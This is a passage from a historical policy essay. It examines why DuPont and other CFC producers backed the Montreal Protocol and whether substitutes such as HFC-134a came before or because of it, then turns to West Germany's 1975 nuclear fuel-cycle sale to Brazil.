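There was hard evidence even before the panel's report. On 16 September 1987, the day that governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a NASA research plane flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. There its instruments found chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine destroys ozone, at about 500 times its normal level, while ozone fell sharply (C&EN, 1988). Heckert wrote his letter almost six months later. Proof of chemical damage over Antarctica had therefore not persuaded DuPont to back a phaseout. The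 company did so only after the panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere, perhaps because those losses made much stricter regulation nearly certain.

Falkner raises another objection to the scientific explanation in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. He argues that the panel's report neither conclusively proved that CFCs were destroying ozone nor required any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs did. In Falkner's view, DuPont saw where the science was heading and acted first so it could help governments design an "orderly" phaseout.

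Falkner probably gives the evidence too little weight, given the Antarctic measurements, but he is right that a company can read such a report and do nothing. The report explains why DuPont acted in March 1988 and not a year later. Any explanation of why it chose a phaseout has to include the cost to the company, which was much lower by 1988 than it would have been in 1975.

### Profit on substitutes

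Maxwell and Briscoe give the best-developed commercial explanation. CFCs had become a bulk commodity with poor margins. Making the likely replacements would take sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plant, which would keep most competitors out. DuPont could sell the replacements as specialty chemicals, in smaller volumes and at higher margins. Forecasters expected them to cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, so a fifth to a tenth of the old tonnage would bring in the same revenue. Most users could afford the higher price because CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

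Only governments could create a market for CFC alternatives, by taking cheap CFCs off sale. DuPont came close to saying this in September 1986, when it wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the "needed incentives" to commercialise alternatives. With those incentives, it expected to introduce alternatives in volume in about five years.

Glas later said more directly that, with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70% of that "about to be regulated out of existence", there was "a tremendous market potential". Greenpeace quotes the remark as evidence of the company's real motive. Dialogue Earth quotes a similar comment from 1988 by the head of the Freon division, about an opportunity for a "billion-pound market", presumably meaning pounds of product. Both remarks seem to come from after the treaty, when a manager would want to talk up the new business. They show that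 DuPont saw an opportunity by then, but they are weaker evidence of why it changed its position in 1986.

Profit alone does not easily explain the timing of DuPont's shift. CFC margins were already poor in 1980, and DuPont already knew of possible substitutes, yet it spent the next six years fighting the regulation that would have created a market for them. This suggests that profit on substitutes made regulation tolerable without making DuPont seek it. DuPont also resisted deep cuts until March 1988, although a quicker phaseout would have brought customers to the new products sooner. This is weaker evidence against the profit explanation, since DuPont had nothing ready to sell and a fast phaseout might have sent customers elsewhere.

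CFCs were also a small business for DuPont. Falkner notes that they made up only 2% of its revenue in 1987, with margins below the company's average. A business that small was unlikely to determine the whole company's strategy, but head office could also give it up fairly easily. This may be why Bedsole could truthfully say that nobody discussed money that week. As Maxwell and Briscoe point out, the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, and the 1988 decision only sped up the change.

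The theory that DuPont changed its position because its CFC patents had expired can be set aside. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the treaty partly because patents no longer protected CFCs. But DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence, and the original CFC patents had expired decades before 1986.

### Fear of stricter rules at home

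Maxwell and Briscoe report that in 1986 Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent it. DuPont officials cooperated with their research. A company gains little by admitting that it supported a treaty to avoid something worse, so the admission deserves more weight than a claim to have followed the science.

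The September statement fits this explanation closely. DuPont asked the EPA to negotiate with an advisory committee of producers, users, environmental groups and federal agencies. It said the results could guide American diplomats, and that any further American regulation should be consistent with international agreements. If the EPA had accepted, domestic rules would have followed the treaty, and a treaty that needed the consent of Britain, France and Japan was likely to be milder than anything the EPA wrote alone.

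Other parts of the government took the threat of EPA regulation seriously. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), a list prepared that March for President Reagan's Domestic Policy Council, opened with the question of how likely a treaty was to take effect within the time expected for EPA regulation. If it did not, American firms could again face limits that their rivals escaped. Two Senate bills in 1987 added to the pressure. According to Haas, when Chafee asked Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, whether his bills were helping to get a strong treaty, Benedick said yes.

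Fear of domestic rules best explains why DuPont backed limits on CFCs in 1986. It accounts for the timing, since the EPA had become active again that spring, and for the modesty of what DuPont offered. In terms of the decision rule, avoiding a harsher control had become much more valuable to DuPont.

The threat of stricter domestic rules is a weaker explanation for what DuPont did in March 1988. In December 1987 the EPA had proposed rules that copied the Montreal Protocol, cutting production to half its 1986 level by 1998. The agency's head, Lee Thomas, said these limits would prevent further deterioration of the ozone layer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. So in early March DuPont had no stricter EPA proposal to head off, and Heckert's letter suggests he expected the Montreal limits to hold.

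The panel's findings brought the threat back. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials recognised that governments would soon bring forward the timetable. Thomas called for a total ban that September, six months after DuPont's announcement. Malloy, an external affairs executive, also warned colleagues that other producers would publicly withdraw from the business if DuPont did not. He wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the credit. Thomas and environmentalists praised the announcement.

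### Binding the European producers

DuPont had been subject to a unilateral American control, the aerosol ban, since 1978 and did not want another. In September 1986 it wrote that limits on CFCs raised "significant trade and economic equity questions" and that only international cooperation would work. American CFC suppliers and users took a similar position in a 1987 trade article, which is included in McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a transcript from a London libel trial. They urged the United States not to repeat the aerosol ban, which they said had hurt American industry and eliminated jobs while doing little to reduce emissions worldwide.

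DuPont's support for the treaty also had a condition. It depended on American officials making sure that no provision gave the European producers a competitive advantage, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Much turned on how the treaty measured each country's use. In American negotiating papers of 1986–87, Haas reports, the formula was

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

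A limit on production alone would have favoured the Europeans, who exported far more of their CFCs than American firms did. Suppose each side may produce 100 units, and the Europeans export 30 of theirs while the Americans export none. To compete for those 30 foreign sales, an American firm would have to divert CFCs from customers at home. Under a limit on consumption, exports do not count against the exporting country, so the American firm could produce more to compete for them. The final treaty limited both production and consumption.

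Rivalry with European producers explains why DuPont insisted on an international agreement, but not why it accepted limits at all. The rivalry affected policy only once American rules looked likely.

The 1988 phaseout announcement can fit this explanation, even though DuPont made it alone and without waiting for the Europeans. One CFC user suspected that other companies would keep making the chemicals and fill the gap, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, but DuPont had not agreed to stop selling while its rivals carried on. It had set a goal twelve years away, and Glas urged all nations to ratify the Montreal Protocol quickly and start work on strengthening it. If they did, every major producer would be under the same deadline well before DuPont had to close its plants.

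### How long the European producers resisted

European producers distrusted the September 1986 announcement. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty in order to exploit it. In January 1987 their industry committee accepted a limit on world production in principle, but only one high enough to allow some further growth, so the European firms were resisting even the freeze that DuPont had endorsed.

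Atochem opposed the treaty the longest, until the negotiations ended in September 1987. Falkner writes that it then accepted, more or less grudgingly, DuPont's view that an international framework was desirable. ICI was less openly hostile by 1988. When DuPont announced its phaseout, Mike Harris of ICI played it down and said it had been "quite clear" that fully halogenated CFCs, the most damaging kind, would eventually disappear. But both ICI and Atochem remained cautious about an early end date. Their governments were similarly cautious. Britain and France had been the most reluctant of the producing countries to sign, and they continued to slow European decisions after 1987.

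Hoechst, the largest West German producer, moved faster. Greenpeace began campaigning against it in late 1987. The company responded by setting up Europe's first recycling system for CFC refrigerants, but still criticized stricter rules. In December 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and Hoechst said it supported an eventual phaseout and promised to stop production by 1999. In April 1989 it brought the date forward to 1995, and Solvay, the only other West German producer, adopted the same target. Hoechst stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company, according to Falkner.

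CFCs brought in about DM 200 million a year, or 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover of roughly DM 40 billion. The company was also shifting from low-profit bulk chemicals, such as CFCs, to higher-profit specialties. Its managers saw little reason to attract more bad publicity for such a small product. By late 1988 its production cuts were already three years ahead of the treaty's second stage, so the promise meant giving up less than it would have for a firm still at full output.

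The Business History Conference summary of a paper on Hoechst gives more credit to outsiders and concludes that public, scientific and media pressure prevailed over the chemical companies. Falkner disagrees in part, pointing out that Hoechst had decided on a phaseout well before the Greenpeace campaign peaked in the summer of 1989, when activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant. The crane protest came too late to explain the decision, but the campaign was already more than a year old by December 1988, and the company's declaration came in direct response to the parliamentary commission. The small size of the CFC business explains why Hoechst gave way easily, but not why it did so when it did, since CFCs had presumably been a small part of the company for years.

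Once Hoechst had committed itself, it and Solvay urged Bonn to press for equal CFC reductions across Europe, so that British and French competitors would face the same limits. DuPont had likewise wanted Washington to seek equal limits on its competitors. Bonn proposed a 1995 deadline for the whole European Community. Britain, France and Spain argued for 2000, and the Community eventually aimed for a worldwide phaseout from 1997.

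By the time governments met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty, the Europeans and the United States had reversed positions. The Europeans wanted CFCs phased out by 1997, and Hoechst was ready to stop making them even earlier, while the United States and Japan held out for 2000. DuPont, the first to call for a phaseout, doubted it could be completed by 1997. The governments agreed on 2000.

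## Did the CFC substitutes come before the treaty or because of it?

The European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes, and some later accounts of the treaty also say that substitutes came first. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) gives two examples. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives", and a 2002 *New York Times* article attributed the treaty's success largely to substitutes that were "readily available". If these accounts are right, a government should expect a producer's support only once a replacement is nearly ready to sell, but if the treaty led to the replacements, a government can act sooner.

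The answer depends largely on whether a substitute counts as available when chemists identify a promising compound, or when a company patents a way to make it, finishes the safety tests or starts selling it. For HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, more than ten years passed between the first of these steps and the last.

### HFC-134a, from candidate to product

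Candidate substitutes for CFCs were easy to find. A good replacement had to be a similar molecule with less chlorine. Swapping one of CFC-12's two chlorine atoms for hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and swapping both gives HFC-32. HCFCs still contain chlorine, but the hydrogen makes them break down sooner, so most of the chlorine never reaches the stratosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine. Patents on both families go back to the 1930s, according to Dugoua.

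*Submarine Exposure Guidance Levels for Selected Hydrofluorocarbons* (National Research Council, 2000) cites two 1979 studies in which animals repeatedly inhaled HFC-134a, so the compound was a serious candidate by then. DuPont said in its 1986 position statement that in 1980 it had published its conclusion that several alternatives were environmentally safe and physically suitable for some uses of CFCs. ICI and Atochem could read that conclusion, so the general direction of the search was not secret.

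The invention of a manufacturing process is harder to date, because companies developed different ones. Dugoua reports that patents mentioning HFC-134a averaged about one a year before 1987 and about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. The count includes patents on using the chemical as well as making it, but it suggests that most of the engineering was done from 1987 onward.

Safety testing of HFC-134a began before the treaty and finished after it. Researchers ran genetic tests on the compound in 1979, and a study of whether it caused cancer in rats when given by mouth appeared in 1984, according to the National Academies. But refrigerants leak as gases, so companies also needed to know how breathing the compound for most of their lives affected animals. In late 1987 and early 1988 the world's CFC producers set up two joint programmes to study the toxicity and environmental effects of possible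 substitutes. In March 1988 DuPont's Joseph Steed told the Los Angeles Times that HFC-134a looked good but that "there aren't any guarantees", because a slight change in a molecule could make it far more toxic. Researchers reported the two-year inhalation study in 1993, according to the EPA.

Companies started production before that result came in. According to Falkner, the trade press in 1988 expected no commercial output before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. *Meeting the Challenge* (Lee-Mortimer, 1994) describes how ICI, which had begun its programme only in 1987, opened a plant at Runcorn in England by the end of 1990. AFEAS's *HFC-134a Production and release data*, compiled from the producers' own reports, gives output of 200 tonnes for 1990, 2,200 for 1991, 26,500 for 1993 and 73,800 for 1995.

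The producers took this risk partly because car makers had jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, although it had not completed regulatory approval and nobody was making it commercially. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) write in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that this promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it.

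When DuPont backed a limit in September 1986, it had a promising compound that had passed some early tests, but it had no long-term inhalation results or commercial plant and was about four years from selling the product. This does not support the claim that DuPont already had a substitute, though it did have a good idea of what the substitute would be.

### Research that came and went with the threat of regulation

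DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, and withdrew the funding in the early 1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe report that all the replacements its scientists had found were too toxic or too expensive. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers would not pay that while CFCs were still on sale.

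DuPont revived the programme in 1986 and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. The earlier programme had cost about $14 million a year, but American consumer prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, so DuPont's annual spending in the 1970s was nearly as high in real terms as in 1988. DuPont could build on this earlier work when it started again, but accounts that credit the treaty with the whole effort leave it out.

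DuPont began both rounds of research when new American limits looked likely, and stopped in between, when the Reagan administration had little interest in limits. The prospect of limits could have caused the 1986 revival, but the treaty itself cannot have, since governments signed it a year later.

### What patents show about the treaty's effect

DuPont is only one company, and its spending is weak evidence of how the rest of the industry responded. Dugoua measured that response by tracking 14 possible CFC substitutes in a study whose final version appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. Twelve of the substitutes come from a list that the industry's environmental programme examined in December 1988, and the other two are compounds for making foam. Dugoua searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name these chemicals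 go by (HCFC-22 has 39 others) and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of them.

The number of both rose steeply after 1987, but chemical research might have been growing anyway. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses and no connection with ozone. From these Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. The comparison takes the form

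countₘₜ = α + β(Dₘ × Postₜ) + λₘ + λₜ + γₜXₘₜ + εₘₜ

where countₘₜ is the number of patents or articles that mention molecule m in year t. D is 1 for a CFC substitute and 0 for a pollutant, and Post is 1 for years after 1987. The two λ terms remove lasting differences between molecules and changes that affected all of them in a given year. X describes the subjects that the documents discuss, and ε is what remains unexplained. The quantity of interest is β, the number of extra documents a year for each substitute.

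For patents, β is about 21, an increase of nearly 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year for each substitute. For articles, β is about 13, against an earlier average of 2.2. The difference becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, about the delay one would expect if companies redirected their research after the treaty. Dugoua stopped counting patents in 1992 and articles in 1995 because American rules on hazardous air pollutants might have affected the comparison group after that.

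These percentages are probably too high, because nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute and are counted more than once. Dugoua also treated all 14 substitutes as a single chemical and compared it with a weighted average of pollutants that had matched its patent counts up to 1985. By this estimate, the treaty added 84 patents a year, an increase of about 135%, and 49 articles, an increase of about 177%. An average fitted only to the early years still predicted the later pre-treaty years well. The rise was also much larger than those Dugoua found by repeating the test on each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it.

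The main result also holds when Dugoua gives more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, or to documents that mention a substitute many times. Public alarm about the ozone hole, rather than regulation, might have driven the research, so Dugoua also looked at six substitutes with industrial uses that consumers never see, such as precision cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them too.

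As Dugoua acknowledges, the estimate combines the effect of signing the treaty with the effects of the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that implemented them. It must also include any effect of the Ozone Trends Panel's findings in March 1988, which were relevant to the substitutes but not the pollutants. The choice of chemicals may also exaggerate the rise, because a list drawn up in December 1988 favours compounds that companies were pursuing by then over those they had tried and dropped. The study gives strong evidence that binding limits, and the expectation of tighter ones, produced a great deal of research, but weaker evidence for the effect of the 1987 text alone.

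### Could DuPont have kept a substitute secret?

Dugoua reasons that if companies had already invented substitutes and kept them secret, the treaty would have given them a strong incentive to patent quickly, before a competitor did, and filings would have jumped within a few months. Monthly counts from 1987 to the end of 1989 show only a gradual climb. DuPont and Allied, the second-largest American CFC producer, filed far more patents than anyone else, but they too applied for most of theirs after 1989. Of the 566 companies that took out patents on the substitutes after the treaty, 87% had not done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents.

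However, in the weeks after the treaty, DuPont and Allied both applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua takes this as a sign that the two firms were ahead on some technologies. The European producers' suspicion may therefore have been partly right, even if "breakthrough" was too strong a word.

Patent counts also leave out much of what a company knows. After years of work on a problem, a laboratory has learned which catalysts fail and which impurities are poisonous, and it need not publish any of this. Dugoua argues that secrets were hard to keep because producers had to test substitutes with their customers, but that applies less to manufacturing methods, which a company can develop on its own premises. A rush of filings would reveal a stock of finished inventions, but not a head start in knowing which experiments to run. DuPont very probably had such a head start after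 spending $70 million on research.

### How the first limits made later ones cheaper

Dugoua uses these results to challenge a well-known, pessimistic model of environmental treaties by the economist Scott Barrett. In the model, many countries join an agreement only when cutting pollution is cheap, so most of them would have made the cuts anyway. On this view, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required little. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were modest but adds that further cuts become cheaper as companies carry out the first ones. By 1990, research prompted by the 50% cut agreed in 1987 had made it affordable to aim for a full phaseout by 2000. In 1992, governments brought the deadline for most CFCs forward to 1996.

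Falkner describes the same sequence but puts more weight on corporate choices. Governments never seriously considered running their own search for substitutes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. The United Nations panel that assessed alternatives included industry experts, and in 1989 it reported that countries could cut the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. The two accounts are compatible. Limits gave companies a reason to look for alternatives, and what the companies found, or said they had found, determined how far governments were willing to go next.

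### Who gained the market

DuPont's expected profit depended on CFC users buying its replacements, but many found other solutions. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and at first insisted they needed it. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method that worked as well as CFC-113, according to Andersen and colleagues. Other companies changed their soldering so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement. Falkner explains the speed partly by the electronics industry's lack of close ties to the chemical companies. Cleaning was also a small part of the cost of a circuit board.

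European spray-can makers also disappointed the producers by switching to cheaper hydrocarbons within two years of the treaty, instead of to HCFC-22 as they had planned. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The larger German manufacturers campaigned against the idea and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbons had 90% of the German household refrigerator market. Hoechst, which had led the move away from CFCs, lost much of the market it had hoped to supply with HFC-134a.

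The chemical companies kept most of the business in car air conditioning and large refrigeration systems, and US safety rules kept hydrocarbons out of American household refrigerators. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once relied on ozone-destroying chemicals had moved to HFCs. Forecasters had expected HFCs to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. At those prices, and if HFCs also replaced 15% of the old tonnage, the producers would have earned 75 to 150% of their old revenue. An expert team that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that substitutes would cost only three to five times as much to make as CFCs. At prices in that range, revenue would have been 45 to 75% of the old level. These estimates are rough because uses differ greatly in size, but the substitutes appear to have been a decent business rather than a windfall.

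A cap on output could also have made the old product more profitable. The EPA gave American producers free permits in proportion to their 1986 output, so the producers could have raised prices as CFCs became scarce and kept the difference. Congress took much of this windfall with a tax on ozone-destroying chemicals, which began in January 1990. The rate for CFC-11 and CFC-12 was $1.37 a pound (about $3 a kilogram), roughly twice their price in the late 1980s. HFC-134a and the HCFCs were exempt. In the decision rule, the tax reduced P, the profit from scarcity, but raised S, the profit on substitutes, because it narrowed the price gap that had stopped DuPont's research in the early 1980s.

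HCFCs were a less secure investment. They were the quickest replacement for many uses, and the 1987 treaty did not restrict them. DuPont and Atochem expanded production, although scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might not remain acceptable. ICI moved faster into HFCs. In 1990 governments set a non-binding goal of phasing out HCFCs by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. Two years later they made 2020 the general deadline, with exceptions until 2030 that American chemical and air-conditioning companies had lobbied for. The shortened schedule still gave producers nearly thirty years to sell HCFCs, which they had always described as transitional.

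### The same companies and the next replacement

HFC-134a spares the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 2006 European Union directive required refrigerants to score below 150 on that scale in new car models from 2011 and in all new cars by 2017. DuPont and the American company Honeywell developed HFO-1234yf, which scores 4, and formed a joint venture to supply it from late 2011, according to Adsale CPRJ. Honeywell is the former Allied, renamed after a merger in 1999, so the two businesses that had led the patenting of CFC substitutes were also first with a replacement for HFC-134a. DuPont spun off its refrigerants business as Chemours in 2015.

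In May 2016, Chemours was already spending $230 million on a large HFO-1234yf plant in Texas (CHEManager, *Chemours Builds Refrigerant Plant in Texas*, 2016). That October, in Kigali, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs. Chemours and Honeywell supported both the amendment and the AIM Act of 2020, which requires an 85% cut in American HFC production and consumption by 2036. The Texas plant opened in June 2019, cost $300 million and tripled the company's capacity, according to Chemours (2019).

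Their support extended to litigation. In 2015 the EPA barred HFC-134a and similar chemicals from a number of uses, and two other producers, Mexichem and Arkema, challenged the rule in court. Arkema is the successor of Atochem, the last holdout against the Montreal Protocol. Chemours and Honeywell joined the case on the EPA's side and, after the challengers largely won in 2017, asked the Supreme Court to restore the rule. The Court declined to hear the case.

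The common account of DuPont fits this later episode much better than it fits 1986. HFO-1234yf had been on sale for several years when Chemours and Honeywell backed a worldwide cut in HFCs, whereas HFC-134a was about four years from the market when DuPont backed a limit on CFCs. But the European Union set its limit for cars before anyone was selling a refrigerant like HFO-1234yf, and without that limit car makers would have had little reason to pay for one.

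## Why did West Germany sell Brazil a full nuclear fuel cycle in 1975?

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with nuclear reactors, as well as enrichment and reprocessing plants that could also make material for bombs. No developing country had bought the complete fuel cycle before. Kraftwerk Union (KWU), a reactor builder owned jointly by Siemens and AEG, was the company with the most to gain.

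KWU's position was almost the reverse of DuPont's. American rules on CFCs had hurt DuPont while its European rivals went on selling, so DuPont wanted those rivals under the same limits. In the reactor trade, KWU was the foreign rival. The United States refused to let its own companies export enrichment or reprocessing technology, so KWU could offer Brazil technology that Westinghouse and General Electric could not, as long as West Germany did not impose the same ban.

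### What Brazil was to get

Brazil planned to buy up to eight large reactors by 1990. Gall (1976), in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all*, valued them at $2 billion to $8 billion, depending on how many Brazil ordered. Five German banks were to lend $1 billion for the first two. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the whole agreement at about DM 12 billion in the long run, the largest single export in German history. Joint German-Brazilian companies would prospect for uranium, enrich it, build the reactors and make their components. Nuclebrás, a new Brazilian state corporation, would manage the programme. West Germany, which had no uranium of its own, would get access to any uranium the joint companies found.

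The enrichment plant would use the jet-nozzle process, which E. W. Becker had developed at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. A mixture of uranium hexafluoride and a lighter gas rushes through a tightly curved channel. The heavier uranium-238 molecules drift towards the outside of the curve, so the gas on the inside contains slightly more uranium-235. A plant has to repeat this step many times, which takes a lot of electricity. In 1975 the process existed only in a pilot plant, and Nuclebrás was to pay for developing it to industrial scale.

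Brazil had wanted gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas in fast-spinning cylinders and use far less power. West Germany owned that technology jointly with Britain and the Netherlands through the Urenco consortium, and Bandarra reports that the British and Dutch vetoed the export. Patti and Spektor (2020), in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, give more of the credit to American pressure, but they also write that Bonn had decided against selling centrifuges as early as May 1974. It did not tell the Brazilians straight away, probably because the news might have ended the talks. Under either account, the centrifuge was the only sensitive technology under discussion that Bonn held back, and the only one it could not export without its partners' consent.

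Brazil had refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Its military government also claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for large construction projects, although a device for that purpose is no different from a bomb. But West Germany obtained some unusual conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect everything West Germany supplied for as long as it remained usable, and any plant that Brazil later built with German know-how.

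Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, later said in Washington that Brazil had accepted "even greater duties" than an NPT member would have. This was a fair description of the know-how clause but not of the whole agreement, which didn't cover anything Brazil developed by itself. Once Brazilian engineers had trained on German equipment, it would be hard to tell which technology was Brazil's own. Gall quotes a semi-official commentary in the Brazilian press, according to which Brazil could presumably develop its own technology from what its technicians learned about the jet nozzle, and the agreement did not rule out nuclear devices in future.

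### Why KWU needed the order

Siemens had developed its reactors under licence from Westinghouse, the world's largest reactor maker. Westinghouse suspended the licence in 1970, after Siemens and AEG formed KWU to compete with it abroad. KWU was then free to bid against Westinghouse, but it had to find enough customers to keep its factories busy.

West Germany's nuclear industry could not get enough orders at home. Peter Hermes, the diplomat who negotiated the Brazilian agreement, said that domestic demand made up only 40% of the industry's business (Hilfrich 2014, *Roots of Animosity*). Protests against a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975 suggested that building at home would get harder. Patti and Spektor describe the reactor builder Kraftwerk Union (KWU) as short of cash and under pressure from trade unions to find markets abroad. The Brazilian order was supposed to secure 13,000 jobs in KWU's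 own offices and factories and bring contracts to some 300 German firms.

Reactor builders had few export markets. The communist countries were out of reach, and most rich Western countries had reactor builders of their own. The IAEA expected Brazil, India, Iran and Mexico to account for more than half of the developing world's nuclear capacity in 2000. According to a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), even the IAEA's forecast was too optimistic, and manufacturers had sold many of their early reactors below cost, with governments making up much of the difference through cheap loans and research money. When Siemens sold Argentina its first power reactor in 1968, for example, Bonn gave the Argentine government an interest-free five-year loan.

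KWU could not count on winning in Brazil on price. Brazil had turned down a West German offer when it bought its first power reactor, Angra 1, from Westinghouse in 1971. Bandarra cites figures from a Brazilian Senate inquiry that put the cost of electricity from the Westinghouse plant at 0.0523 cruzeiros a kilowatt-hour, with the next cheapest bid 13% higher. The American government's export bank also helped to finance the purchase. KWU therefore had a strong reason to add something to its offer that Westinghouse was not allowed to sell.

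### How Westinghouse lost Brazil

Westinghouse and KWU sold reactors that run on enriched uranium, which most of the non-communist world bought from the AEC. In the summer of 1974 the AEC ran short of enrichment capacity and stopped signing new contracts. It also reclassified as conditional its contracts for 45 foreign reactors, including two in Brazil and ten in West Germany. The State Department's senior science official admitted to Congress that the government had seen the shortage coming and had not acted. A Westinghouse spokesman said the company had thought it "pretty well had that business locked up" until the Brazilians lost their firm fuel contracts.

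Gall doubts that Westinghouse's hold on the orders was ever that secure. The shortage cannot have started Brazil's talks with Bonn, which Patti and Spektor date to February 1974. Days after the signing, the American embassy wrote in *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* that it could not tell how far Brazilians who already favoured a German deal had exaggerated American unreliability. The shortage probably sped up the negotiations and made the German package more valuable, since a country that doubts its fuel supplier has a respectable reason to want its own enrichment plant.

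In January 1975 Westinghouse tried to match West Germany's offer with a similar package, and at about the same time the engineering company Bechtel offered Brazil power plants and an enrichment facility. The State Department quickly made clear that it would not permit such transfers, partly because Brazil was outside the NPT. France, the other serious bidder, offered reactors with guaranteed fuel but also refused to supply enrichment technology, which left West Germany as the only bidder offering the full package.

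The American control covered enrichment and reprocessing, but it also lost American firms reactor sales that their government was happy for them to make. General Electric and Westinghouse told the embassy that they expected no contracts as the main builder in the eight-reactor programme. Because Brazil wanted everything from one supplier, these lost orders count as forbidden sales under the decision rule, even though nothing forbade them, and KWU gained from them. If all suppliers had applied the same control, the American firms would have avoided this loss and KWU would have had to compete on price and credit again.

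### The argument with Washington in 1975

West German and Brazilian negotiators settled the outline of the deal on 12 February 1975, and Bonn informed the American ambassador a week later. In early March Fred Iklé, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the West Germans to wait until the supplier countries had agreed on a common policy. Berndt von Staden, the West German ambassador in Washington, delivered the reply on 21 March. According to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Bonn saw little prospect of an agreement among suppliers and believed that "in view of the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry" it should delay no longer.

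Iklé answered that countries like Brazil had no economic reason for such plants. The United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. He also expected trouble with Iran. Washington had refused to let Iran, a full member of the NPT, store plutonium from American-supplied fuel, and Iran could now ask why Brazil, which rejected the treaty, was getting better terms.

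Three days later, Hermes wrote more frankly to von Staden about the commercial risk. If Bonn gave in, he wrote, it might lose the deal without doing anything for non-proliferation, and "we cannot exclude the possibility that the Americans would ultimately step in." This is the standard fear of backfilling, and the American offers of that winter made it understandable. The State Department had blocked those offers, but a German official could reasonably wonder how long it would keep blocking them with billions of dollars at stake.

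At a meeting in Bonn in early April, the Americans reduced their request, proposing that West Germany go ahead with the reactors and delay only the enrichment and reprocessing plants, according to the U.S. Department of State telegram on the talks. KWU made its money on reactors, so it would have lost little if Brazil had accepted this. The West Germans replied that Brazil would not, and that the safeguards they had negotiated were already stricter than anything the suppliers were likely to agree on. West Germany signed the deal in June, about seven months before the suppliers settled on their first guidelines.

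Bonn could take this line partly because the request came only from Iklé and other officials below the top of the American government. President Gerald Ford did not mention the sale when the West German president and foreign minister visited him in mid-June. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, wanted good relations with Brazil and thought that France might take the order if West Germany dropped it. He was furious at his own officials for leaking their objections and told them, "We are not a nonproliferation agency." Congress and the newspapers were much more hostile to the sale. But in October Schmidt felt able to say publicly that the American government had never protested, and von Staden had to correct him.

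In February 1976 the United States supported the safeguards agreement between West Germany, Brazil and the IAEA, which the sale needed to proceed. Kissinger became more worried later that year and asked Bonn to stop further exports of this kind, but conceded that he would not act against the Brazilian sale.

### Carter and the blueprints

Jimmy Carter campaigned for president in 1976 on a promise to stop the sale. After the election his running mate, Walter Mondale, privately asked Schmidt not to carry out the agreement before the new administration took office. Schmidt agreed to delay the next step, in which German firms would hand over the blueprints for the sensitive plants.

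In December 1976 the outgoing Ford administration tried to persuade Brazil to suspend its purchases of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Seymour Rubin, a lawyer close to Carter, went to Brasília as a secret envoy for both Ford and Carter. In return for the suspension, he offered a US commitment to supply reactors and fuel. Brazilian officials had already signalled that they might accept a moratorium, but not a cancellation. Patti and Spektor argue that Carter's more confrontational approach then undid this progress.

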